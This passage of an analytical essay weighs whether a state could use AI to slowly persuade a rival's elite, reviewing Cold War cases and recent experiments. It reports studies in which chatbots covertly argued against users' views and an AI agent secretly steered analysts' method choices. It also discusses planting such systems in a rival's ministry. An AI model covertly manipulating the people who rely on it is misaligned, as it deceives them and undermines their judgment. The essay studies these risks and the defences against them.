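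By then Ronald Reagan had proposed a missile defence in space, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, organised a committee of scientists who wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether they still opposed such defences. The Americans did, and the two groups began visiting each other. Velikhov also gained access to the leader, which every persuader in this field needs. In December 1984 he accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later.

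*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of the physicists involved, describes what followed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and continued the moratorium through 1986. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries set up seismic stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov got the government's approval over a weekend, and American seismologists had their instruments in Kazakhstan by 9 July. Roald Sagdeev led studies that advised the Soviet Union to develop cheap countermeasures to Reagan's defences instead of copying them.

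The strongest scholarly case that these contacts mattered is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, which is based on Russian archives and interviews. His earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), notes that once Soviet politics opened up after 1989, advocates of disarmament had more freedom to promote their ideas but less success in getting the government to adopt them. A closed system gives outsiders few ways in, but an idea that reaches the top can become policy almost at once. In the more open American system, the House of Representatives voted for strict limits on nuclear tests in August 1986, but the Senate took another six years to agree.

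Gorbachev had other reasons to listen. Snyder (1988) argued that his economic reforms required cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West, so he adopted strategic ideas that served those reforms. The armed forces had also lost much of their influence in the ruling coalition. Many American conservatives instead credit Reagan's military spending, which they think the Soviet Union could not afford to match. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, calls this mythology but claims only that Gorbachev's positions came "at least in part" from the scientists and other campaigners. That seems about right, since these campaigners gave a leader who already wanted to spend less on weapons some respectable and practical ways to do it.

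The scientists' advice on countermeasures was meant to protect the Soviet second strike by ensuring that Soviet missiles could still get through, so Moscow could follow it without trusting Washington. An attacker would instead be asking a rival to give up retaliation. The seismic stations produced data that both sides could check, and von Hippel and his co-authors recall that demonstrations and visits attracted much more attention from governments than papers did. A superhuman persuader might find similar proposals for a rival state, but they would survive the same scrutiny only if they were good for that state.

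### Reagan and *The Day After*

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw the film the following month. In January 1984 he gave a warmer speech about the Soviet Union, and he later signed a treaty with Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles.

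The film is a good example of a vivid message reaching a leader without going through his advisers, since Reagan watched it himself at Camp David. He had been an actor and took films seriously. But he had already called nuclear war unwinnable in 1982, and he proposed his missile defence seven months before he saw the film. He also faced other pressures around that time. About a million people had demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a nuclear weapons freeze. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan received a briefing on American nuclear war plans that he also found sobering, and he later learned that a NATO exercise that November had frightened some Soviet officials. He was also about to run for re-election.

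According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the missile treaty. Meyer has said no such telegram existed.

The diary entry is better evidence, and an attacker would find little reassurance in it. Reagan concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The film apparently strengthened his wish to avoid war without weakening his belief in the threat to retaliate. A rival might be able to use AI to make a more upsetting film, but it could not count on the viewer drawing the conclusion it wanted.

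### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The most direct test of slow AI persuasion found almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

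Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the conversation came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. In a 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Even if the open conversation's effect of 0.36 shrank to 40 per cent of its size, it would be about four times the effect of the covert campaign.

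The covert chatbot probably had few opportunities, since people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. A persuader may wait a long time for a subject to come up, and will stop being covert if it keeps raising the subject itself. Campaigns outside the laboratory also struggle to get attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one American campaign targeted with AI text messages replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience. Several used the AI to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

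Eight weeks is also much shorter than the years an attacker might have. If a campaign gained one point every eight weeks and nothing faded, it would gain more than 30 points in five years. If only 40 per cent of the accumulated gain survived each eight-week period, the total would never get above 1.7 points, because new gains would eventually only replace what had faded. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

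### Aiming at a few hundred officials

An attacker would need to persuade only a small group of officials in China, not the public. The Communist Party's Central Committee has about 200 full members, and fewer people have any say over nuclear weapons. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Attention is less of an obstacle with officials who deal with Taiwan, because they have to read about it every day. An intelligence service could also spend years on each of them. But these officials have firmer opinions than most chatbot users, and much more to lose by changing them.

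Influencing hostile leaders' analysis might work better than arguing with them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in data analysis to study some data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's preferred method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

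The agent's preference for a particular recommendation at the end had a much smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. Together, its preferences at the earlier steps and at the end predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations. An attacker might likewise gain more by influencing the assumptions in a rival's war games than by arguing that war was unwinnable. Analysts who had assumed that ports would close after three days would conclude that war was unwinnable and defend that conclusion as their own.

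This is the most worrying evidence for the slow route, and it seems to contradict the chatbot experiment. But the chatbot opposed views that people already held on a subject they could ignore, while the agent advised on technical choices that people had to make and may not have cared about. Whether to fight for Taiwan is not that kind of choice, though it depends on many technical estimates. The specialists also trusted the agent as a tool for their work. To exploit similar trust, an attacker would have to get its own system into a Chinese ministry or tamper with a Chinese system.

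### How the rival would respond

A persuasion campaign that lasts for years gives the other side time to notice and counter it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AIs argue for or against conspiracy theories that nearly 4,000 Americans were unsure about. The AIs could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increases. A government that controls the press and its officials' training can deliver such corrections constantly. It can also warn officials about foreign persuasion, since even a short warning helped protect people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

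China's leaders have studied what happened to the Soviet elite and are determined to prevent the same thing in China. In a December 2012 speech that later leaked, Xi Jinping said the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed because its ideals and convictions had wavered. A few months later, a party circular called Document No. 9 warned officials against seven mostly Western ideas, including constitutional democracy and a free press. Even the Soviet Union monitored its scientists' foreign contacts. In January 1960, the president of its Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation to a disarmament meeting in Geneva.

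Security services could also look for signs that officials' opinions had a common source. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, 77 per cent of the specialists justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes in nearly the same words. If officials in several ministries began to explain in similar phrases why Taiwan was not worth a war, investigators would have reason to check what those officials had been reading.

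Such investigations would catch sincere people too. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that Soviet agents had penetrated the agency. His search wrecked the careers of several loyal officers and hampered American spying on the Soviet Union for years. A Chinese official who thought a war would be a disaster might keep quiet if investigators treated that opinion as a sign of foreign influence. The attacker would then lose the people most likely to argue for restraint in a crisis.

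The rival could also run its own campaign. In the mid-1990s a Chinese general reportedly told Chas Freeman, a former American official, that Americans would care more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. An AI could make that argument to members of Congress for years, and American law would restrict it much less than Chinese censorship restricts foreign arguments aimed at Chinese officials. If both campaigns worked, each country's elite would think Taiwan was not worth a nuclear war, and the United States would have less reason to expect its demands to succeed.
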